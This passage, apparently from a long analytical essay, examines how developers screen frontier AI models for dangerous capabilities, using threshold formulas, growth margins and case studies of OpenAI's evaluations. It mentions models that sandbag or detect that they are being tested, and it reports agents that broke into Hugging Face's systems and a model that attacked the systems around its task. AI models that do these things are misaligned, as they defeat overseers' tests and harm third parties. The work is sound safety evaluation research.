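The calculation so far doesn't show whether missing 1%, or 30%, is acceptable. That depends on the cost of a miss. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous given its general score, $L$ the expected loss if the developer releases a dangerous model without special safeguards, and $s$ the chance that a full assessment averts that loss. The assessment costs $C$. It is worth running when its expected benefit, $p \times s \times L$, is greater than $C$, which means when

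$$p > \frac{C}{sL}$$

With a cost of $1 million, a loss of $10 billion and an even chance of averting it, the limit is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.5 \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0002 = 0.02\%$$

So the developer should test any model with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the average skipped model in the table is more likely than that to be dangerous.

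Combining this rule with the joint normal model gives the cut-off. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance of danger falls to 0.02% at a general score of about 0.5, so the developer has to test the 31% of models that score higher. With stakes this high, screening avoids almost no testing at a correlation of 0.6, because the chance doesn't fall to 0.02% until a score of about −1.4 and the developer has to test 92% of its models.

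A long record of harmless results wouldn't change that conclusion, because the developer would need about 15,000 harmless results from similar models to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.02%. A developer facing these stakes can skip the assessment only if it has a prerequisite argument.

Many developers would say they are limited by staff and time rather than money, with perhaps only a few virologists and three weeks until release. The rule can account for these limits if $C$ is the full cost of the assessment, including the profit lost to a delay and the value of testing other models with the same experts instead. The original cut-off of 1 would be right if that cost were about $29 million at a correlation of 0.9, or about $200 million at 0.6. A delay to a major product could plausibly cost $29 million.

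If a team can do only eight assessments however much money it has, it should test the eight models most likely to be dangerous. That limit is a convincing reason to leave other models untested for a single release, but a much weaker reason to do so permanently, because we can use the same numbers to estimate what another team of testers would be worth. At a correlation of 0.6, a model just below the cut-off has a 4% chance of being dangerous, so testing it averts an expected loss of $200 million.

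$L$ is the least reliable number in the rule, because most of the dangerous models might never reach an attacker who is both able and willing to use them. If only one in a hundred led to a $10 billion disaster, $L$ would be $100 million and the limit would rise a hundredfold to 2%. The developer would then test 11% of its models at a correlation of 0.9 and 28% at 0.6. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. They recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with adequate safety margins, and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce.

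The developer also bears all of $C$, while the public would bear most of $L$. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set the cut-off too high, even if its calculations were correct. This is a good reason for outsiders to review the cut-off.

### How far models improve before the next screen

A cut-off has to allow for progress that nobody will measure until the next screen. Suppose a developer would be worried by a task horizon of $H$, screens every $m$ months, and expects horizons to double every $T$ months. A model line that is just below the cut-off today will still be below $H$ at the next screen if

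$$\text{cut-off} = \frac{H}{2^{m/T}}$$

If a 16-hour horizon would be worrying and the screen is repeated every six months, the cut-off is about 5.7 hours when horizons double every four months and about 8.8 hours when they double every seven months.

| Time between screens | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14.5 hours | 13.5 hours | 13.2 hours |
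| 3 months | 11.9 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 6 months | 8.8 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 12 months | 4.9 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.6 hours |

Only the ratio of $m$ to $T$ matters. If progress becomes twice as fast, a developer can keep the same cut-off by screening twice as often. Besides being cheap, quick screens can be repeated often, which allows a higher cut-off. A developer that can run its benchmarks every month can set a cut-off more than twice as high as one that screens every six months, and so sends fewer harmless models to the experts.

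The seven-month figure is METR's long-run trend, and the 3.6-month figure is Faisal's for recent frontier models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives figures between the two, about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. A developer that based its cut-off on the long-run trend would therefore have set it too high for the past two years.

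Forecasts of this growth have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she considered that much too conservative, and by November the best horizon had reached about a working week. Growth can also speed up between screens. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a six-month interval, the safe cut-off would be 3.4 hours instead of 5.7. That example is severe but not absurd, since METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before, although the finding concerned a benchmark index and doesn't translate directly into task horizons.

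Progress also comes in steps. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 1.5 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The measured factor was about 2.4. Part of the jump may be noise. When METR left out its publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is about 1.4 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, close to the trend. With either figure, a six-month margin would have covered this step, but a margin for two and a half months might not have.

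A constant doubling time is least reliable for short horizons, because of the flat stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. For a developer worried about one-hour tasks, the same margin would put the cut-off at 21 minutes, inside that stretch.

### Screening by calendar or by event

The formula assumes that a model can improve for $m$ months without anyone screening it. If the developer screens every new version before anyone uses it, the margin can be smaller because it only has to cover what changes between versions and what users can add with better tools. Many policies call for a screen at each major change and at least every six months.

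A regular testing schedule matters because people can overlook a change in ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework of the time at 10% for testing frequency. The review argued that the schedule shouldn't depend on noticing a jump in ability, since by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. It also objected that the company adjusted its testing to an undefined "safety buffer". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a little more specific about the buffer. It sets the pass mark below the capability threshold because a developer can't test all the time, and it measures the gap in effective compute or months.

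The margin should also include the time needed to respond. If the full assessment and new safeguards together take a month, a developer that screens every six months needs a seven-month margin. With a doubling time of four months, the extra month lowers the cut-off from 5.7 hours to 4.8.

### Allowing for measurement error and better elicitation

METR puts the usual error in a time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and says it is larger for recent models. Dividing the cut-off by two allows for the usual error. A model's abilities can also grow after release as people find better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this often happens quickly, and suggests that developers leave room for it or treat a test result as valid for a limited time. If better elicitation might multiply the horizon by 1.5, the cut-off for a four-month doubling time becomes

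$$\frac{5.7}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 1.9 \text{ hours}$$

For a seven-month doubling time, the cut-off is about 2.9 hours. Heron has a two-hour horizon, so it would get the full assessment under the first cut-off but not under this one.

Another way to handle measurement error is to compare the cut-off with the top of a model's confidence interval. A 5.7-hour cut-off would exempt GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's central estimate, but the upper limit of about 5.8 hours is slightly above the cut-off, so the model would go to full assessment. This is fairer than a fixed factor, because a precisely measured model needs a smaller margin. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for better measurement.

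Errors that overstate a model's ability are less worrying for a screen because they mostly cause false alarms. METR analysed its data in many other reasonable ways, most of which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Fitting other curve shapes lowered them by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower them by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

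However, some corrections raise the horizons. They rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler took account of people who had tried a task and failed. A model measured at 4.5 hours would then have a true horizon of 5.8 to 6.6 hours, above the 5.7-hour cut-off. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so nobody knew the true difficulty of the tasks that mattered most for strong models. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which suggests that developers need wider margins now than a year ago.

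A model's horizon can even fall when the model gets better. METR recalculated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the change could only improve the model's results. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A 10-hour cut-off would therefore exempt the improved model from the full assessment but not the original.

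METR found that curves with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. Using such curves would also reduce this problem. A developer should choose its method before it sees the results, because a company eager to release a model could otherwise find a reasonable analysis that puts the horizon below the cut-off.

### Both stages have to work

The overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages:

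$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{flagged})$$

If the full assessment recognises 90% of the dangerous models it receives, the developer catches 89% of all dangerous models when the correlation between general scores and dangerous capability is 0.9, but only 63% when it is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, a perfect full assessment would raise the share caught to only 70%, whereas lowering the cut-off to the average score would raise it to 86% with no change to the full assessment.

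The second factor is a conditional probability, and a developer can't simply copy it from a study of other models. It may be higher than average, because a model that scores unusually well on general tests may also be easier to recognise as dangerous. It may be lower if one fault affects both stages, as when a model that deliberately underperforms scores just above the cut-off and then conceals its ability from the experts too.

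Repeating the screen helps less than it would if the results were independent. Two independent screens that each flagged 70% of dangerous models would together flag 91%. But a model that knows a lot of virology and is bad at programming will score low on the same programming tests every time. A second screen catches models that the first missed through random error or that have improved since, but it can't correct for choosing the wrong measure.

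### A model of detection rates

The fullest mathematical treatment of these problems is by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale and ask how long it takes testers to notice that AI has passed a threshold on it. Tests at each level of danger, $u$, have a detection rate, $r(u)$. A high rate means that testers will probably notice soon after a model reaches that level. If the threshold is $y^*$ and models have now reached $y_t$, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is

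$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The chance is 100% when a model crosses the threshold and falls as models go further past it. It falls quickly if there are good tests for the levels just above.

The paper's illustrations use a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. If the detection rate is fairly low across the whole scale, testers have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that the threshold has been crossed, and those who do notice are late by 1.5 units of progress on average. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay to 0.5 units. If a unit takes four months, the average delay falls from six months to two.

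The results get much worse when good tests run out soon after the threshold. Suppose the lower rate is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 from there to level 10. Then

$$P(\text{unnoticed}) = e^{-(0.5 \times 1 \,+\, 0.1 \times 4)} = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$$

which matches the 40% that Bova and colleagues report. With the higher rate up to level 6, the chance is only about 10%, because the strong tests between levels 5 and 6 do most of the work. If the threshold itself lies beyond the good tests, the chance of never noticing rises above 80%.

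A screen needs a measure that can still distinguish between models at the cut-off and for some distance above it, so nearly saturated benchmarks are best avoided. The growth margin helps by lowering the cut-off. A cut-off at the worrying horizon of 16 hours would have been at the edge of what METR could reliably measure in May, whereas one of two to six hours was well within the range. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that testers of dangerous capabilities measure both at the critical level and within some margin of it.

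Bova and colleagues also simulated ways of spending a limited testing budget. If testers build tests only for the level they think models have reached, they underestimate the danger by a growing amount, because each new estimate starts from an earlier one that was too low. If they build tests only for the threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may not be ready when one reaches it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. They also find that testers who start late must spend more in less time to get even a moderate chance of detection.

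The model is better for comparing testing strategies than for setting a real cut-off. It assumes that tests never give false positives, so it can't be used to weigh misses against false alarms, which is the main trade-off in screening. It also puts every danger on one scale. Bova and colleagues considered evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that real detection rates were too difficult to infer from them. Later guidance on margins, including that of Raman and colleagues, has been mostly qualitative, and nobody seems to have estimated the rates since.

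### When every frontier model is above the cut-off

A fixed cut-off gets less useful as models improve, and a large safety margin speeds this up. Dividing the worrying horizon by $2^{m/T}$ means that, on trend, the frontier passes the cut-off $m$ months before it reaches that horizon. With a doubling time $T$ of four months, the factor of two for measurement error adds another four months, and the factor of 1.5 for elicitation adds just over two. The frontier therefore passes the 1.9-hour cut-off about a year before it reaches 16 hours. During that year, the developer fully tests every frontier model even though none may have reached the worrying level. Without the two extra factors, the cut-off would be 5.7 hours. If a company had adopted that cut-off in December 2025, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the frontier would have passed it by February.

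The joint normal model shows the same decline, for example, when the correlation is 0.6, the danger level and the cut-off stay fixed, and the average AI model improves in both general and dangerous ability.

| Improvement of the average model | Models that are dangerous | Models sent to full assessment | Dangerous models missed | Skipped dangerous models, as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
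| None | 2% | 16% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 50% | 14% | 2.2% |
| 2 standard deviations | 50% | 84% | 4% | 2.2% |

With a fixed cut-off, the number of dangerous models that skip the assessment triples before it levels off, because so many more models are dangerous. The cut-off looks safer because the miss rate falls, but it also saves less and less work.

A cut-off that every frontier model exceeds amounts to a rule that they all get the full assessment. That may well be the right rule, since there are few such models and they are the most likely to be dangerous. But the developer still has to decide which of them to test first, and a yes-or-no result doesn't help with that.

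The fixed cut-off remains useful for models behind the frontier, including small or cheap ones and those from companies that are a year or two behind. A group of models that trails the frontier by 12 months reaches the cut-off 12 months later, and the screen can exempt most of them until then. Heron Mini has a 40-minute horizon, so it is exempt under a 1.9-hour cut-off. If its successors double their horizon every four months, they will reach the cut-off in about six months.

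Raising the cut-off would restore the saving, but it requires evidence that models between the old and new cut-offs are harmless, or that society has become better at withstanding the harm. A cut-off defined as a distance behind the best model rises without this evidence. If the best horizon doubles every four months, a rule that exempts models with less than a quarter of that horizon would, after eight months, exempt a model as capable as today's best.

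## Would cheap tests in each domain make a better first stage?

The main alternative to a general screen is to give every new model short automated tests of the dangerous abilities themselves, and to reserve the experts for models that score high. The developer doesn't have to guess how much virology a model knows from how well it programs. Heron Mini, the hypothetical small model that skipped the full assessment because of its 40-minute horizon, would at least have to answer some virology questions first. OpenAI has described this two-stage design most fully. Microsoft intends to move in this direction, and Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations already test for dangerous abilities directly.

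### How OpenAI's two stages work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical ability, cyber ability, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or could complete the whole engineering process without people.

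The first stage consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests that approximate a capability threshold. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The second stage, a "deep dive", can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it uses the deep dives to check that the automated tests are "measuring the right things".

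Staff run the automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools and the highest settings. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

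A high score therefore doesn't require OpenAI to run a deep dive, so the indicative threshold is weaker than a screening trigger. OpenAI can also apply safeguards without a deep dive. It treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In September 2026 it treated GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, as High in both biology and cyber. A general cut-off near the frontier might well have exempted a model like Luna.

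General ability still helps decide which models OpenAI tests. The framework applies to:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example when customers can fine-tune them
- updates and smaller copies with unexpectedly large gains in ability

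The last item is the weakest, because someone has to measure an update to discover that its gain was unexpectedly large. OpenAI also says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. Running the automated biology and cyber tests on every fine-tuned version would catch most of these gains at little cost.

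OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (the share of flagged models that are dangerous) and high recall (another word for sensitivity), but gives no figure for either. In the framework, OpenAI calls the deep dives "periodic" but doesn't say how often they happen or whether they ever include the low-scoring models needed to estimate recall.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the related objection that ruling out danger requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI accepts that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which the 2025 framework doesn't mention.

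OpenAI (2026) partly answered this on 28 May with a second document, which was written mainly to meet Californian and EU requirements and has the same title as Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving numbers, and confirms that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It also states that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has, which is a sensible standard for a first stage.

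The 2026 document also adds light evaluations that OpenAI may run between full assessments, when it updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed. For its most capable models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its published risk report. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves some paperwork, but people may keep using the older model long after its successor is released.

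### Where the cheap tests and the experts disagreed

The best public record of both stages is for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened security as soon as it could no longer rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability, and confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later. During those 25 days, it had to find out how far it could trust its own benchmarks.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort. But the transcripts gave OpenAI reason to doubt the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it remembered. So OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. The original score may have been inflated, but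 the conclusion that Astra was much stronger than Sol was right.

The costly tests gave conflicting results. Besides breaking into the hardened browser, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web searches. Since the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, a company that had commissioned only Irregular's tests could reasonably have rated Astra lower.

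One automated biology test asked models to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, below both the 7.6% scored by its predecessor, Sol, and the indicative threshold of 30%. But when SecureBio asked models to design proteins within a limited time and computing budget, Astra was the first it had tested to produce usable designs. Both results could be correct, because predicting and designing are different skills. A developer that ran only the first test would have concluded that Astra was less capable than Sol.

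SecureBio's test of evading biosecurity screening was also hard to interpret. Astra's average score was almost the same as Sol's (0.728 against 0.726), but the averages did not show that one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria. Expert reviewers then questioned whether that answer would work efficiently and reliably in practice, so its automated grade may have been too high.

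OpenAI's system card for Astra is unusually open about faulty tests. In a first stage, some of these tests would cause false alarms, and others would fail to flag models that need further testing.

| Test | Problem | Likely effect on a first stage |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Astra remembered flaws from its training data | False alarms |
| Protein binding | A variable name revealed that only one protein was correct | False alarms |
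| SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws | The public grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, which limited scores | Misses |
| OPQA, a test of AI research ability | Some problems were impossible under the test conditions | Misses |
| DNA design | The grader relied on another AI model's predictions, not laboratory results | Either |

The protein test shows how much a small leak can matter. Suppose an answer counts only if the model picks exactly the right proteins. With five candidates there are 31 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. If a clue reveals that only one protein is correct, a guess succeeds 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the way to the indicative threshold. Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's models detected this clue, and OpenAI has retired the test.

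### Do cheap tests predict costly ones?

In biology, the best evidence comes from trials that compared novices with and without AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Novices without AI did about as well on only one test, a longer virology exercise. So on most of these tests, a model that could answer the questions could also help novices answer them.

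That help carried over much less well to a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices doing complex biological tasks by hand. AI helped them get started and progress further through the protocols, but it didn't always increase the number who finished in the time available. Participants who used the models more didn't do better, though the heaviest users may have been those who were struggling. One likely reason for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask.

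The laboratory trial is a good reason not to call a model dangerous based on its score on a set of questions. It is a weaker objection to using those questions as a first stage, where exaggerating the danger mostly causes false alarms. Screening depends mainly on whether models with low scores are nearly always harmless in the laboratory. There seems to be no direct evidence on this, since researchers have little reason to spend months testing a weak model with human participants.

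Even a large trial might not show whether a model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the definition doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose a model raised the share of novices who could create a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. That increase could matter a lot if millions of people had access, but in a trial with 200 novices in each group, probably no one in either group would succeed. Developers would have to infer the danger from how novices performed on easier steps along the way.

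Cheap tests seem to predict expensive ones better in cyber, because a short test and a real attack both end with a program that either works or doesn't. Astra's large gains on automated tests preceded its successes under expert supervision. Cheap tests are worse at predicting endurance, as GPT-5.3-Codex's failures in Irregular's long scenarios showed.

In AI research, a low score on short tasks is more informative than a high one. Astra beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that Astra can plan and run training at frontier scale. However, a score below a threshold can go out of date within one release. Astra scored 78% on finding real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, below the indicative threshold for High. Eleven weeks later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was High in AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2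 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The same card rates the lower-cost GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cyber but below High in self-improvement, another difference between domains that a single general score could not have shown.

### Cost, saturation and small developers

The domain tests that take little work are mainly sets of questions. Agent tests can take as much work as measuring a task horizon. SRE-Bench, for example, has 262 programs to analyse, and four attempts at each make 1,048 runs, about as many as METR needs for a horizon. OpenAI's requirement for strong tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse adds to the work, although a general screen without them would be less trustworthy too.

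The second stage can be quick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biology assessment that took 18 days from first access to final report, with preliminary findings after four. The assessment found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump. Its most important finding was that an early version of the model, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. A knowledge benchmark wouldn't have revealed this problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests.

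Domain tests become too easy about as quickly as general ones. OpenAI has retired both benchmarks that it used to assess High cyber ability, and Astra scored at least 99% on two of the six automated cyber tests that replaced them. Harder biology tests exist, but their indicative thresholds are tentative. OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set one threshold at 75% accuracy on a composite test of how coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored 42%, so a modest error in the threshold wouldn't have changed the result.

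Leaked questions are hard to avoid in cyber. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* explains that a model may have seen a known flaw during training, or may look it up if it has internet access. Cutting off the internet prevents lookups but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. In biology, developers can use unpublished results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that OpenAI built from 21 private experimental results supplied by seven academics. That protects the answers, but the small sample makes scores imprecise. If answers were marked simply right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

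A small developer can run public question sets as easily as general benchmarks, which is why METR's template for such companies includes both. It would struggle to commission private experiments or replace tests every few months. Cyber tests of agents also need secure equipment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company without strong isolation could cause real harm by running a seemingly cheap cyber test on a capable model.

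| | General measure | Cheap domain tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One result serves every domain | Low for questions, higher for agent tests |
| Most likely miss | A model with one unusually strong ability | A danger for which nobody has a good test |
| Effect of saturation | Can't rank strong models | The same, but experts must write the replacements |
| Leaked questions | Inflated scores, mostly false alarms | The same, though private experiments can help |
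| Small developers | Can run public benchmarks | Can run public questions, but may lack secure equipment for agents |

On balance, domain tests make the better first stage for biology and cyber, because they measure something much closer to the danger. But OpenAI still treats autonomous replication and the ability to undermine safeguards as research topics, and hasn't yet settled on thresholds and tests for them. A general measure gives some warning about dangers like these, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the domain tests.

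### Full assessment after any one signal

The simplest way to combine them is to run the full assessment if any one signal reaches its cut-off. Suppose a general screen misses 10% of dangerous models and a cyber test misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 2%:

$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

In practice some faults would affect both, such as poor agent software or a model that detects it is being tested and underperforms. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and its scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance on those tests, though mostly because of his general concern about it.

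Suppose a shared fault hides 5% of dangerous models from both screens. To keep the overall miss rates at 10% and 20%, the screens must miss 5.3% and 15.8% of the remaining models. If those errors are independent, the share that both miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053 \times 0.158 \approx 0.058$$

or 5.8%, almost three times the figure for independent screens. A third screen with the same fault and a 20% miss rate would reduce this only to 5.1%. Fixing the shared fault would reduce it to 0.8% with no new screen at all. Money for a third benchmark would therefore often be better spent on elicitation. OpenAI's planned response to underperformance is either to find elicitation that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score.

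Each added signal increases false alarms. If each signal has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model and the errors are independent, two signals flag 19% of harmless models, five flag 41% and eight flag 57%. In a company with 50 models, 45 of them harmless, five signals would produce about 18 false alarms. Assessing those models and the five dangerous ones, at two team-weeks each, would take about 47 team-weeks, less than half the 100 needed to assess every model.

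The real number would probably be lower, because a strong but harmless model tends to set off several signals at once. The developer can also save work by matching the assessment to the signal. A model with a high cyber score needs assessment only by security engineers, while one with a high general score should go to experts in every domain. Raising all the cut-offs is a worse solution, because each signal would then miss more of the dangerous models. With five independent signals, each could flag only 2.1% of harmless models to keep the combined false alarm rate at 10%.

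### Signals that don't depend on a score

The most useful additions are facts about a model that don't depend on how well it performs, such as what it was trained on. Poor answers don't change a model's training data, so this signal is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a benchmark. A model with substantial training on biological sequences or virology should get biology tests, whatever its general score. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests that OpenAI applies to its own life-science model, from laboratory troubleshooting to predicting how viruses evolve, and also has sections on cyber and AI self-improvement.

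Heavy fine-tuning is a similar signal if the rule accounts for the subject of the training as well as its amount. Elapsed time, as in Anthropic's old six-month rule, is the easiest signal to audit but the least precise, since it also triggers retests of models that haven't changed.

Experts should be able to order a full assessment for reasons that no rule anticipated. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do this, and so could the officer in charge of Anthropic's 2025 policy. This discretion works best when experts can only add tests, because if they can also cancel an assessment that a score has triggered, they will come under pressure to do so shortly before a release.

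Incidents are valuable because they occur under real conditions, but the harm may already have happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a new test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of simulated runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cited the incident and the early results for Astra together as evidence of growing risk. An incident should therefore trigger tests of similar models as well as the one involved.

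### Checking a random sample of exempted models

To measure how many dangerous models the combined rule still misses, a developer has to give the full assessment to a random sample of exempted models. No developer seems to have published a policy of doing this. OpenAI's deep dives could provide this measurement if some covered randomly chosen low-scoring models.

Suppose a screen has exempted 40 models, one of which is dangerous, and the developer can afford to check four. A simple random sample has a 10% chance of including the dangerous one. The developer can do better by checking more of the models just below the cut-off, as long as every model has some chance of selection. Say it checks three of the ten closest to the cut-off and one of the other 30. If there is an 80% chance that the dangerous model is among the closest ten, the chance of finding it is

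$$0.8 \times \frac{3}{10} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.25$$

To estimate the total number of misses, the developer counts each dangerous model it finds as one divided by that model's chance of selection. One found among the closest ten counts as 3.3 misses, and one found among the other 30 counts as 30. These estimates are very rough for a single company. But if ten companies in the same position pooled their results, they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 65% from simple random samples.

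If a model hides its ability from the experts as well as from the screen, the developer will record the skip as correct, so the true miss rate is at least as high as the measured one. The experts should therefore use different tools and methods from those who ran the screen, and spend longer on elicitation.
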